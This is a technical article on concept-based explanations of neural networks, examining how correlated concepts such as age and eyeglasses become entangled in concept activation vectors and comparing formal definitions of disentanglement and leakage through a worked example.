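# Disentangled concepts in concept-based explanations: can a representation encode only the concept of interest?

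## How a concept explanation is made and how correlated features get into it

Concept-based explanations describe what a neural network's output depends on in words that people already use. While a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the output, a concept-based explanation assigns a number to a named property, such as age, gender, a beard or stripes. The number is meant to measure how much the network relies on that property. Any property that people can recognise and label in data can serve as a concept, even if the network was never trained on that label. For example, someone may want to know whether a network trained to recognise zebras relies on stripes, or whether one trained to classify skin lesions relies on the ruler lying beside a mole.

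Concepts are often correlated in the data. Older people wear glasses more often than younger people, and in a collection of celebrity portraits, beards and neckties tend to appear on the same men. If a method identifies "age" inside a network by comparing photographs of older and younger people, it will label everything that differs between the two groups as "age", including the glasses. Researchers call this entanglement. They have defined it in several competing ways, but the basic idea is that a representation named for one concept also encodes another.

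### From activations to a score

Each layer of a neural network represents the input as a list of numbers called activations. For example, a layer with 512 units represents each photograph as 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. Most concept-based explanation methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that photographs with more of the concept lie further along it.

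Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned that assumption into a procedure. The analyst first gathers a probe dataset: positive examples that show the concept, say photographs of striped objects, and negative examples, usually random images. The positive set can be small. For one class, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The analyst then runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the vector perpendicular to it, pointing to the side of the positive examples, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The procedure doesn't require retraining the network or having its training data.

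A classifier that can read stripes off the activations does not prove that the network uses stripes. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of the field, point out that such a classifier may detect a mere correlation. Kim and colleagues therefore added a second step, Testing with CAVs, or TCAV. Take the activations of one zebra photograph, move them a tiny step along the CAV for stripes, and see whether the network's output for "zebra" rises or falls. The rate of change is the directional derivative. For an input x with activations z(x), a class output h and a CAV v, it is

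S(x) = ∇h(z(x)) · v,

where ∇h, the gradient, lists how fast the output changes with each activation. The TCAV score of a concept for a class is the share of that class's inputs for which S(x) is greater than zero. A score of 1 means that a step towards stripes raises the zebra output for every zebra picture, and a score near 0.5 means that the step has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random sets. As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues refitted each CAV many times, typically 500, with new random negatives, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with those of CAVs that separate one random set of images from another. The test removes chance results, such as a high score for dots in the zebra class. But it only establishes that a direction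 has a repeatable effect on the output, so a vector that mixes stripes with something else in the same proportions every time will pass.

The score also ignores the size of each derivative, so one of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that this makes the score unstable for concepts with little influence. The CAV stabilizes as the probe dataset grows, but the sign of a derivative near zero can keep changing from one run to the next. *α-TCAV* replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve on which a derivative near zero counts as about one half.

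Another approach builds named concepts into the network from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks in two parts, one that predicts a fixed list of concepts from the input and one that predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For knee x-rays, the concepts were ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer was the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that value and see how the answer changes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes the design's appeal in these terms. The design does not keep correlated features out, because the first part of the network can predict "bone spur" from anything that tends to accompany bone spurs. Koh and colleagues warn in a footnote that such a model could still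 show high concept accuracy if the validation set were skewed. In their bird dataset, they gave every bird of a species the same concept labels by majority vote, so a crow whose wings are out of view is still labelled as having black wings, and the network can get that label right only from the rest of the picture. The predicted concept values can also carry extra information about the answer, a fault called leakage.

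### Two ways of fitting the vector

The direction of a CAV depends on how the analyst computes it. The original TCAV code defaults to a linear support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave the widest possible gap between the positive and negative examples, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) calls a CAV taken from a classifier's weights a filter CAV and proposes a pattern CAV instead. The pattern CAV is the covariance of the activations with the concept label, divided by the variance of the label. For a concept that is either present or absent, it points from the mean activation of the negative examples to the mean activation of the positive ones.

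Classifier weights describe how best to combine the units to predict the label, whereas a pattern describes how the units change with the label. The two can differ a lot, because a classifier will put weight on a unit unrelated to the concept if this cancels noise in a unit that is related. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional example in which the model was insensitive to the concept and they could vary the angle of the noise. The classifier's CAV shifted away from the concept direction to avoid the noise, so the measured sensitivity depended on the noise angle. The pattern CAV did not shift and correctly showed no sensitivity. On three image datasets in which they controlled the concept, pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction at every convolutional layer of a standard image network, although the classifiers were better at distinguishing images with the concept from those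 without it.

That advantage holds only if the unwanted signal is unrelated to the label. If it is a second concept that tends to occur with the first, the covariance includes it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes this point about pattern CAVs for confounders, which are features that correlate with the right answer without causing it. When the confounder's labels correlate with the features that do matter, the vector points along a mixture of the confounder and those features. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated directions to future work.

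### Age and eyeglasses

An example small enough to work by hand shows how large the effect can be. Let a be +1 for an older person and −1 for a younger one, and let g be +1 for a person with eyeglasses and −1 for one without. Both values of each variable are equally common, and a and g agree in 90% of the photographs. The average of a times g is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is also their correlation. The layer has two units, with a separate unit for each concept. The first unit's activation is a plus noise and the second's is g plus noise, where the noise is independent and has variance s. The model's output is the second activation, so it depends on eyeglasses and not on age.

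The pattern CAV for age is the covariance of each activation with a, divided by the variance of a. The covariance is 1 for the first activation and 0.8 for the second, and a has variance 1, so the vector is (1, 0.8). More photographs of the same kind will not improve it, because the 0.8 comes from the population and not from sampling error.

A least-squares classifier chooses the weights that best predict a from the two activations. The solution is the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix multiplied by their covariance with the label. The matrix has 1 + s on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, and after dropping a common factor the weights come out as

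w ∝ (0.36 + s, 0.8s).

At noise variance 1 this is (1.36, 0.8). At noise variance 0.01 it is about (0.37, 0.008), which is almost entirely the age unit. With no noise the eyeglasses weight is zero, because the first unit gives a person's age exactly and the second adds no information. As the noise grows, the ratio of the eyeglasses weight to the age weight rises towards 0.8, its value in the pattern CAV. If the two units have different noise, the eyeglasses weight is 0.8 times the noise variance of the *age* unit, so the classifier relies more on eyeglasses when the age unit is noisier.

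This matters in practice because the concepts people care about tend to be hard to learn. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that concepts in probe datasets are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. In a skin-cancer network, Nicolson and colleagues' classifiers reached 80 to 90% accuracy on rulers and dark image borders, but at best 60 to 75% on the clinical features a dermatologist would ask about.

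The TCAV score depends on the directional derivative of the output along whichever vector the analyst uses, scaled to length 1. The gradient of the output is (0, 1) for every photograph, so this derivative is the scaled vector's eyeglasses component.

| Vector that stands for age | Components (age unit, eyeglasses unit) | Directional derivative | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age unit alone | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
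| Pattern CAV | (1, 0.8) | 0.62 | 1 |
| Least squares, noise variance 1 | (1.36, 0.8) | 0.51 | 1 |
| Least squares, noise variance 0.01 | (0.37, 0.008) | 0.02 | 1 |

All three fitted vectors give age the highest possible score, 1, in a model that ignores age. The clean direction is also misleading, because its derivative is exactly zero and TCAV counts zeros with the negative values, so a concept with no effect looks like one with a negative effect. The significance test does not catch the false scores of 1. Vectors from random images point up the eyeglasses axis about half the time and so average 0.5, whereas the age CAV scores 1 in every run, provided the probe dataset is large enough to fix the sign of a component as small as 0.008. The smooth score of Schnoor and colleagues helps only partly. With its steepness set to 1, the three fitted vectors would score 0.73, 0.69 and 0.51, so the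 nearly clean vector would correctly show age as nearly neutral, but the other two would still show it as having a positive effect.

The result for age does not depend on the example's linear output. Nicolson and colleagues note that a single CAV always scores exactly 0 or 1 at a layer with no non-linearity after it, so they avoid such layers. But in this example, passing the second activation through any rising curve would change only the size of the derivative from photograph to photograph. Its sign would stay positive, so age would still score 1.

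### Three sources of the trouble

The layer in the example encoded age and glasses separately, so the correlation came from the probe dataset. If the analyst balances the photographs so that older and younger people wear glasses equally often, the covariance between a and g falls to zero and both methods return (1, 0). Using only photographs of people without glasses would also work. Correlation can also come from what the model learned in training or from an overlap in meaning between two concepts, and choosing better photographs does not fix either of these.

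Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, isolated the effect of the probe dataset. They trained a skin-cancer network on images without any microscope artefact, so the network could not have learned to rely on one, and the artefact's correct importance score was zero in every test. They then tested the network with nine datasets, pasting the artefact into more and more of the melanoma images to raise the correlation between artefact and diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.94. An importance score from classifier accuracy rose with the correlation and reached 12% of the total over 18 concepts and classes. Scores from two kinds of CAV stayed high and drifted without following the correlation. The network was the same in all nine tests, so its training cannot explain the changes.

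A concept classifier can be accurate and still rely on correlated features. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a classifier for each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", and collected images without a horse that the classifier mislabelled as horses. They then trained a second classifier with those images as its only positive examples. Although its training images contained no horses, it distinguished horse pictures from others almost as well. Across all concepts, the second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Some of that similarity is expected because the first classifier selected the second's positive examples. The 74% accuracy is harder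 to explain this way and must have come mostly from settings and backgrounds.

The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones, although people think about them less. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show that a CAV can depend strongly on the somewhat arbitrary choice of what counts as "not the concept". Nicolson and colleagues ran into this problem when they used skin lesions without any vascular structures as the negatives. The vectors for "regular" and "irregular" vascular structures, which should point in different directions, were more similar to each other than "regular" was to any other concept. This was probably because the two vectors shared a negative set and both had partly learned "has vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the TCAV scores from these vectors could not be interpreted.

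Carefully designed probe images can separate concepts that are correlated in the training data. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with captions written into them, varying how often the caption matched the picture. For the caption CAVs, they shuffled all the pixels outside the caption so that the CAVs could not encode the picture's content. The TCAV scores closely tracked how much each network used the picture, as measured by its accuracy on images without captions.

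Correlation that the model learned in training behaves differently. Suppose the network learned from photographs in which age and glasses went together, and its second unit now responds to g + 0.5a. With perfectly balanced test photographs, the pattern CAV for age is (1, 0.5). TCAV again gives a score of 1, but this time the score is correct, because an older person without glasses gets a higher output than a younger person without glasses. The shared unit is part of how the network handles age, so a vector that left it out would misdescribe the network. A least-squares classifier with little noise leaves it out almost entirely, returning a vector very close to (1, 0).

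Nicolson and colleagues used Elements, a computer-generated dataset of coloured and textured shapes, to look for correlations between concepts that a network learns in training. When every combination was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was small but positive, and when red and triangle only ever occurred together, it came close to the similarity of a concept with itself. In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" also got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class and the network misclassified none of the 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. The experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of training from the effect of the probe images. By their description, the probe images used only shapes that occur in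 the dataset, so the red examples would have been triangles too. Work on real photographs often has the same ambiguity. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions in networks trained on celebrity portraits, and they attribute this to fitting each vector without regard to the others. But the portraits used to train the networks came from the same collection as those used to fit the CAVs.

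Some concepts, such as "sky" and "blue", are linked by what they mean. A shape that is red all over cannot be blue or green, and in the Elements networks the vectors for different colours pointed partly away from each other, so the vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". Kim and colleagues expected vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, to be far from perpendicular, and considered this useful. They suggested fitting a vector directly between two such concepts to find which matters more. No collection of photographs could remove this kind of dependence, and it is not clear that removing it would be desirable, since whether "red" includes "not blue" depends on what the user means by "red".

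### What goes wrong for the user

Suppose an auditor checks whether the hiring model in the age-and-eyeglasses example treats older applicants differently, using the same photographs, and gets a TCAV score of 1 for age. The auditor blames age and the company collects more photographs of older people, but the model still treats applicants with and without glasses differently. Kim and colleagues reported findings of this type for two widely used image networks, including that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". That may well be true, but the score alone doesn't show whether the network responded to gender or to hair, clothing and kitchens in the pictures that defined "female". In their own checks, a vector for "CEO" ranked pinstripes highest among pictures of stripes, which suggests that the vector also encoded suits.

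The error can also run in the other direction. Suppose the output is the eyeglasses activation minus half the age activation, so the model counts age against people and the true effect of a step in age is −0.5. Along the pattern CAV (1, 0.8), the effect is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so age scores 1 and appears to help. The least-squares vector gives the same wrong sign at noise variance 1 but the correct sign at 0.01. An audit using that vector would therefore miss the age penalty if the photographs were blurry enough.

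Some methods correct a model by suppressing a CAV, but suppressing a mixed vector can itself damage the model. In the earlier example, the model ignores age and its output is the eyeglasses activation alone. Removing everything along the supposed age direction (1, 0.8) from its activations changes the output to 0.61 times the eyeglasses activation minus 0.49 times the age activation, so the model now gives older people lower scores.

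## Definitions based on what a concept representation contains

In the hiring example, every wrong result came from a vector labeled "age" that encoded eyeglasses. An obvious remedy is to require that a representation of age encode only age. Researchers have formalized this requirement in several ways, and a representation that scores perfectly under one formula can score poorly under another.

The disagreement is easiest to see if the age-and-eyeglasses layer has no noise. There are then only four kinds of photograph. Older people with glasses have activations (1, 1) and younger people without glasses have (−1, −1), and each group makes up 45% of the collection. Older people without glasses have (1, −1) and younger people with glasses have (−1, 1), and each group makes up 5%. The pattern CAVs are still (1, 0.8) for age and (0.8, 1) for eyeglasses. A vector's reading of a photograph is the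 sum of the photograph's activations, each multiplied by the matching component of the vector. The age CAV's reading is 1.8 for an older person with glasses, 0.2 for an older person without, −0.2 for a younger person with glasses and −1.8 for a younger person without.

### Angles between vectors

Erogullari and colleagues use a geometric definition: two concepts are entangled if their CAVs point in similar or opposite directions. For concept i among n concepts, they define orthogonality as

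O_i = 1 − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(v_i, v_j)|,

which is one minus the average absolute cosine similarity with the other CAVs. They interpret a value of 1, where the vector is perpendicular to all the others, as perfect disentanglement. A value of 0 means that all the vectors lie along one line. The two pattern CAVs have a cosine of 1.6/1.64, or 0.976, so each has an orthogonality of only 0.024. The least-squares vectors reach 0.13 at noise variance 1 and 0.96 at noise variance 0.01.

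In this example, a low orthogonality correctly signals that the vectors mix concepts, but a high one doesn't guarantee that each vector encodes only its own concept. The vector (1, −0.8) is perpendicular to the eyeglasses CAV (0.8, 1), so the pair has an orthogonality of exactly 1. But the reading along (1, −0.8) falls when someone puts on glasses, and someone who used this vector for age to audit the model that depends only on eyeglasses would conclude that age lowers the output. Turning both vectors outwards by the same angle works better in this symmetrical example, because it gives the two clean units, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both pairs have an orthogonality of 1, and random vectors in a layer with hundreds of units usually score very close to 1 too. For this reason, Erogullari and colleagues, who train CAVs with a penalty on pairs that are not perpendicular, also check that each vector still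 separates photographs with its concept from those without.

The average can also hide a pair of entangled concepts. The celebrity portraits have labels for 40 attributes. If the vectors for two attributes coincided and every other pair were perpendicular, each of the two would still have an orthogonality of 1 − 1/39, or 0.97. The formula uses absolute values, so it also counts opposed vectors, such as those for "red" and "blue", as entangled.

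### Ranking the other concept's examples

The formal definition that Nicolson and colleagues give concerns readings and not angles. A CAV v for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

z⁺ · v > z⁻ · v

for every positive example z⁺ and every negative example z⁻ of the second concept. In the example, this would mean that sorting the photographs by their age reading puts everyone with glasses above everyone without. But younger people with glasses, at −0.2, come below older people without them, at 0.2. By this definition the age CAV is not entangled with eyeglasses, even though it gives them 80% as much weight as age.

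An age vector could meet this condition only if its eyeglasses component were larger than its age component, so that it ranked younger people with glasses above older people without them. It would then no longer rank older people above younger ones. The same conflict arises in any dataset that contains both examples with only the first concept and examples with only the second. A vector that ranks its own concept correctly can therefore meet the definition only where one kind is missing, as in the versions of Elements where every red shape was a triangle. Real CAVs rarely rank even their own concept perfectly, since the classifiers behind them are typically 80 to 95% accurate. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare cosines in their experiments.

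A looser version would count how often the ranking holds. In random pairs of one person with glasses and one without, the pattern CAV for age gives the person with glasses the higher reading 99% of the time. But the clean age unit does so in 90% of pairs, counting ties as half, because most people with glasses are older. A test for mixing therefore has to account for how strongly the concepts themselves are correlated.

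### Information in excess of the true label

Research on bottleneck models makes this allowance with mutual information, I(X; Y), the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Half the people in the example wear eyeglasses, so the uncertainty about eyeglasses, called entropy and written H, is 1 bit. Knowing a person's age reduces it to 0.47 bits. Age and eyeglasses therefore share 0.53 bits, and an exact prediction of age must contain that much information about eyeglasses.

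*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) counts only information above this amount as leakage, in the bottleneck sense of the word. It has two measures, which Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) restate in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. With c for a concept's true label, ĉ for its predicted value and y for the answer, they are

inter-concept leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j)] / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)))

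concept-task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

Inter-concept leakage is the information that two predictions share beyond what their labels share. Concept-task leakage is the information that a prediction contains about the answer beyond what its label contains. Dividing by the entropies adjusts for how much information there is to share, and the maximum sets negative values to zero.

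Exact predictions of age and eyeglasses have no leakage of either kind, but the pattern CAVs have a lot. The age reading takes four different values, so it reveals exactly who wears glasses as well as who is older. It shares 1.47 bits with the reading of the eyeglasses CAV, so the inter-concept leakage is (1.47 − 0.53)/1.47, or 0.64. If the task is to predict whether the person wears glasses, the concept-task leakage is 1 − 0.53, or 0.47. Rounding age readings above zero to "older" and those below zero to "younger" restores the exact age label and removes the leakage.

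The subtraction can miss leakage. Suppose that a network predicts age only from eyeglasses, labeling people with glasses "older" and people without them "younger", and that blur in the photographs flips 10% of its predictions at random. It is right about age 82% of the time. Its age prediction shares 0.53 bits with eyeglasses, exactly as much as true age does. When paired with an exact prediction of eyeglasses, this age prediction therefore has an inter-concept leakage of zero, although the only concept it encodes is eyeglasses.

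A related measure partly closes this gap by also checking how well each prediction matches its own label. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, train a classifier to predict each concept j from the representation of each concept i. They record the share of correctly ranked pairs, as in the 99% and 90% above, in a table π(ĉ, c). A second table, π(c, c), holds the results when the classifiers get the true labels in place of the representations. For k concepts, the oracle impurity score is

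OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences. It runs from 0 to 1. Exact predictions get 0 and the pattern CAVs get 0.14, which is low because true age already ranks 90% of pairs correctly and leaves little room for excess. The blurred eyeglasses get 0.18, entirely because they predict age badly.

The score is based on the idea that correlated predictions are a fault only where they are more correlated than the data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "beard" because a person has no hair. There is some evidence that representations with low impurity scores also capture how concepts relate. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) compared the score with separate measures of this. On most datasets, methods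 that did better on one of these measures, robustness, also had lower impurity.

### Information left once the true value is known

Conditioning on the true label addresses the blind spot. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. Given the true age, an exact age prediction reveals nothing more about eyeglasses, the blurred eyeglasses reveal 0.21 bits, and the pattern CAV reveals all of the remaining 0.47 bits. This quantity equals what the prediction and true age together reveal about eyeglasses, minus what true age reveals alone. It is therefore never smaller than the difference that inter-concept leakage would give for the same prediction and the true eyeglasses label.

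*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the predicted concepts ĉ hold about the answer y beyond what the true concepts c provide. The paper estimates leakage by comparing the errors of two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the true and predicted concepts together. A few estimates came out negative, although the real quantity cannot be negative. Because c includes all the named concepts, the measure can miss mixing among them. For example, if the answer is whether a person wears glasses and eyeglasses are also a named concept, the leakage is zero even if the age prediction encodes whether the person wears glasses.

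Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, require the representations of two attributes to share no information once the true value of either attribute is known. Formally, I(z_1; z_2 | s_1) = I(z_1; z_2 | s_2) = 0, where z_1 and z_2 represent the attributes and s_1 and s_2 are their true values. The two units in the example meet this requirement even with noise, provided the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other, but the readings of the pattern CAVs do not.

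A stricter condition covers everything in the input, whether or not it has been named as a concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary training rewards a representation for encoding all of its concept but never penalises it for encoding more. In the worst case, it could encode the whole input. They therefore add the requirement I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0, which means that once the concept's true value C_j is known, the representation Z_j provides no further information about the input X. The exact age label meets this requirement, but the age unit with noise does not if the noise comes from the photograph, for example from its lighting, because the unit's value then also provides information about the lighting.

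Removing all information beyond the label can be harmful if the label is coarse. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, use the example of a system that recognises both what people are doing and who they are. "Walking" covers strolls and brisk walks, and some users hardly ever walk briskly, so pace is correlated with identity even within that label. Making the activity and identity representations independent given "walking" can erase the difference between a stroll and a brisk walk, which the system needs to tell walking from running. Hu and Chen instead condition on finer groups, such as strolls and brisk walks. Datasets seldom label these groups, so the method must find them by clustering, and clusters that mix several groups can cause the same loss.

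### Inside and outside a subspace

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, represent a concept by a subspace, which can contain several directions, and train classifiers on the part of the activations inside it and on the part outside. They do not account for correlation between the concepts. They use "leakage" to mean information about the concept that remains outside its subspace, which is almost the reverse of its meaning for bottleneck models. The table shows their four measures for the noise-free example, with the age unit as the subspace for age.

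| Measure | What the classifier predicts | Best value | Worst value | Age unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Age, from inside | 100% right | 50% right | 100% right |
| Leakage | Age, from outside | 50% right | 100% right | 90% right |
| Purity | Eyeglasses, from inside | 50% wrong | 0% wrong | 10% wrong |
| Interference | Eyeglasses, from outside | 0% wrong | 50% wrong | 0% wrong |

The 50% values are what a classifier gets by always guessing the more common label, and the 0% and 100% values are what it gets from all the activations. Retention and leakage together show whether a concept is contained in its subspace, while purity and interference show whether it is disentangled from another concept.

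The age unit holds only age, yet it scores poorly on leakage and purity because the classifier outside the subspace can infer age from eyeglasses, and the one inside can infer eyeglasses from age. High leakage can also mean that the network stores a second copy of the concept elsewhere, and an analyst cannot tell from the number alone which is the case. Naowarat and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that good disentanglement cannot be achieved if the concepts are fundamentally entangled.

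Their measures can also give different results depending on which concept's subspace is tested for the other concept. A subspace for gender, with two labels, has only one dimension and can encode little information about 28 professions, whereas a subspace for profession can easily contain gender. In their experiments on a language model, the gender subspace looked disentangled from profession, but the profession subspace was not fully disentangled from gender.

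### Nothing about eyeglasses, or nothing extra

Two of these groups use "purity" in nearly opposite senses. Naowarat and colleagues call a representation of age pure if it is useless for predicting eyeglasses, while Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call it pure if it predicts eyeglasses about as well as true age does. The three versions of "age" from the example show the difference.

| Measure (ideal value) | Exact age | Pattern CAV reading | Blurred eyeglasses |
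|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-concept leakage (0) | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Bits about eyeglasses, given true age (0) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Oracle impurity score (0) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Purity, as error in predicting eyeglasses (50%) | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Exact age scores perfectly on every measure that compares it with the true label, but in the last row it is far from the ideal and no better than a prediction made from eyeglasses alone.

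Reaching the ideal in the last row would greatly reduce accuracy. An age prediction that contains no information about eyeglasses must be "older" equally often for people with and without them. Since 90% of one group and 10% of the other are older, such a prediction can be right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Funke and colleagues worked out a similar case exactly, for two normally distributed attributes with a correlation of 0.8. Ordinary regression estimated each attribute with a weight of 0.81 on its own measurement and 0.14 on the other's. These are the least-squares weights of the age-and-eyeglasses example at noise variance 0.1. The estimates explained 91.9% of the variance, but only 87.6% on new data without the correlation. Forcing the two estimates to be independent changed the weights to 1.07 and −0.46, and the variance explained fell to 69.8%, and to 65.0%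 on the new data. Requiring them to be independent only given the attributes' true values produced weights of 1 and 0, which explained 90.9% of the variance both with and without the correlation.

The same calculation shows that perpendicular vectors and independent readings are different goals. The clean vectors are perpendicular but give correlated readings. The weight vectors of the two independent estimates have a cosine of −0.73, so their orthogonality is only 0.27.

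The stricter requirement, that the representation contain no information about eyeglasses, suits people who need to keep an attribute private. A company that shares age predictions but must not disclose who wears glasses has to accept less accurate predictions. Complete concept erasure also reduces accuracy. In this population, if no classifier can read age from the remaining activations, those activations can predict eyeglasses correctly at most 60% of the time, so no method could remove all information about age and leave the information about eyeglasses intact.

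For explanations, it makes more sense to require that a concept's representation contain nothing beyond that concept. If bone spurs and narrowed joints tend to occur in the same knees, a correct prediction of bone spurs will be informative about joint space, and a radiologist has no reason to want that information removed. But the radiologist does need the value for "bone spur" to hold nothing beyond bone spurs, because otherwise, Almudévar and colleagues argue, correcting it may also change other information that the second part of the model uses. The results of Funke and colleagues favour the same requirement for a model that must work where the correlation is different.

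Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that bottleneck models often need additional information because their concept lists are incomplete. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales will do badly if its representations hold only the listed concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra part of the representation supplies what the listed concepts lack for predicting the answer, and the information about each listed concept is in a separate part that a user can change. The user then gets only a partial explanation, but Espinosa Zarlenga prefers this to a model with no leakage and much lower accuracy. That is reasonable for someone who mainly wants to correct predictions, but an auditor who has to account for the whole decision would still have to find out what the extra part contains.

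People who edit activations, for example to add a necktie to a portrait without adding a moustache, need to know how much each concept changes. Measures of information do not capture this. Without noise, the readings of (1, 0.8) and (1, 0.001) contain the same information, since each takes four distinct values. But for the same change in age, a step along (1, 0.8) changes the eyeglasses activation 800 times as much as a step along (1, 0.001).

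## Definitions based on changing one concept and keeping the rest fixed

Other definitions of disentanglement concern how much a representation changes when something in the picture changes. The basic idea is that a representation of age should change when age changes and stay the same when anything else changes. Hu and Chen still define disentanglement this way in 2026. This idea doesn't depend on how often age and eyeglasses occur together. But it requires changing one concept while keeping the others fixed, which is easy for some concepts and may make no sense for others.

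### Matching the factors that produce the data

Researchers often assume that a dataset comes from a set of generative factors, such as shape, colour and position, and call a representation disentangled if its parts match those factors. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) asked what counts as a factor. They based their answer on symmetries in physics, which are transformations that change some properties of a thing and leave others unchanged.

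Their example is a grid on which an object can step up, down, left or right and can change colour around a circle of hues. If it steps off one edge, it reappears at the opposite one. These changes form a mathematical group, which roughly means that any two can be combined into another and any one can be undone. The group splits into horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it divides into three independent subspaces that each respond to only one kind of change. A subspace can have any number of dimensions, so colour could be represented by one number for hue or three for red, green and blue.

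Not every list of factors can be separated in this way. Turns of a solid object about three axes are not independent, because a 90-degree turn about the first axis and then the second leaves the object facing a different way from the same turns in the opposite order. A disentangled representation therefore has to keep all rotations in one subspace. Other groups of transformations can be split in several ways, some of which mix colour with position. Higgins and colleagues consider the split into colour and position the natural one, but their definition does not require it. We can use the definition to test whether a representation respects a given list of concepts, but not whether the list is a good one.

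Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, start from the causes of the data. They allow factors to be correlated through common causes, provided that no factor causes another. For example, a 3D printer may print certain shapes only in certain colours, which makes shape and colour correlated, but repainting an object does not change its shape. Their test uses Judea Pearl's notation do(G = g), which means setting a factor G to the value g by force, whatever normally determines it. For a representation Z of factor G_i, they measure

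d( E[Z | do(G_i = g_i)], E[Z | do(G_i = g_i, G_j = g_j)] ),

the distance between the average of Z when someone sets only G_i and its average when they also set another factor G_j. If Z encodes only G_i, the distance is always zero.

In the noise-free age-and-eyeglasses example, suppose that everyone in the collection became older but the same people wore glasses as before. The average reading along the pattern CAV (1, 0.8) would be 1. If everyone also put on glasses, the average would be 1.8, so the distance is 0.8. For the vector (1, 0.001), the distance is 0.001. For the exact age label, it is zero, even though that label predicts eyeglasses correctly 90% of the time.

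Suter and colleagues show that labelled data can be enough to estimate these averages, without altering any photographs. The average reading for older people in the collection is 1.64, which is too high because 90% of them wear glasses. Half of the whole collection wears glasses, so the correct estimate gives equal weight to the average readings for older people with glasses (1.8) and without (0.2), which gives 1. This correction needs labels for all the other factors, and it is impossible if the collection contains no older people without glasses.

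### Alignment with the user's concepts

A variable can depend on a single factor and still be of no use to the person reading the explanation. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, imagine a user with one knob for each factor and a display of the variables that the machine has learned. The user turns the knobs one at a time and tries to give each variable the name of the knob that moves it. A representation is aligned if this works. Formally, each learned variable M_j must have the form

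M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j),

where π(j) picks out one factor for the variable and N_j is independent noise. The definition has two conditions. As long as its own factor stays fixed, M_j must not change, even if someone forcibly changes all the others. And as its own factor increases, M_j must, on average over the noise, either always rise or always fall.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement under a slightly generalised version of Suter and colleagues' test. Alignment also requires the second condition, so a representation can be disentangled without being aligned. For example, a unit that holds the last digit of a person's age depends only on age, but as age increases it repeatedly rises to 9 and drops back to 0. It has the same value at 25 and 65, so nobody could work out a person's age from it. For a concept with only two values, such as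 "beard" or "no beard", the second condition adds little, because it only requires the two averages to differ.

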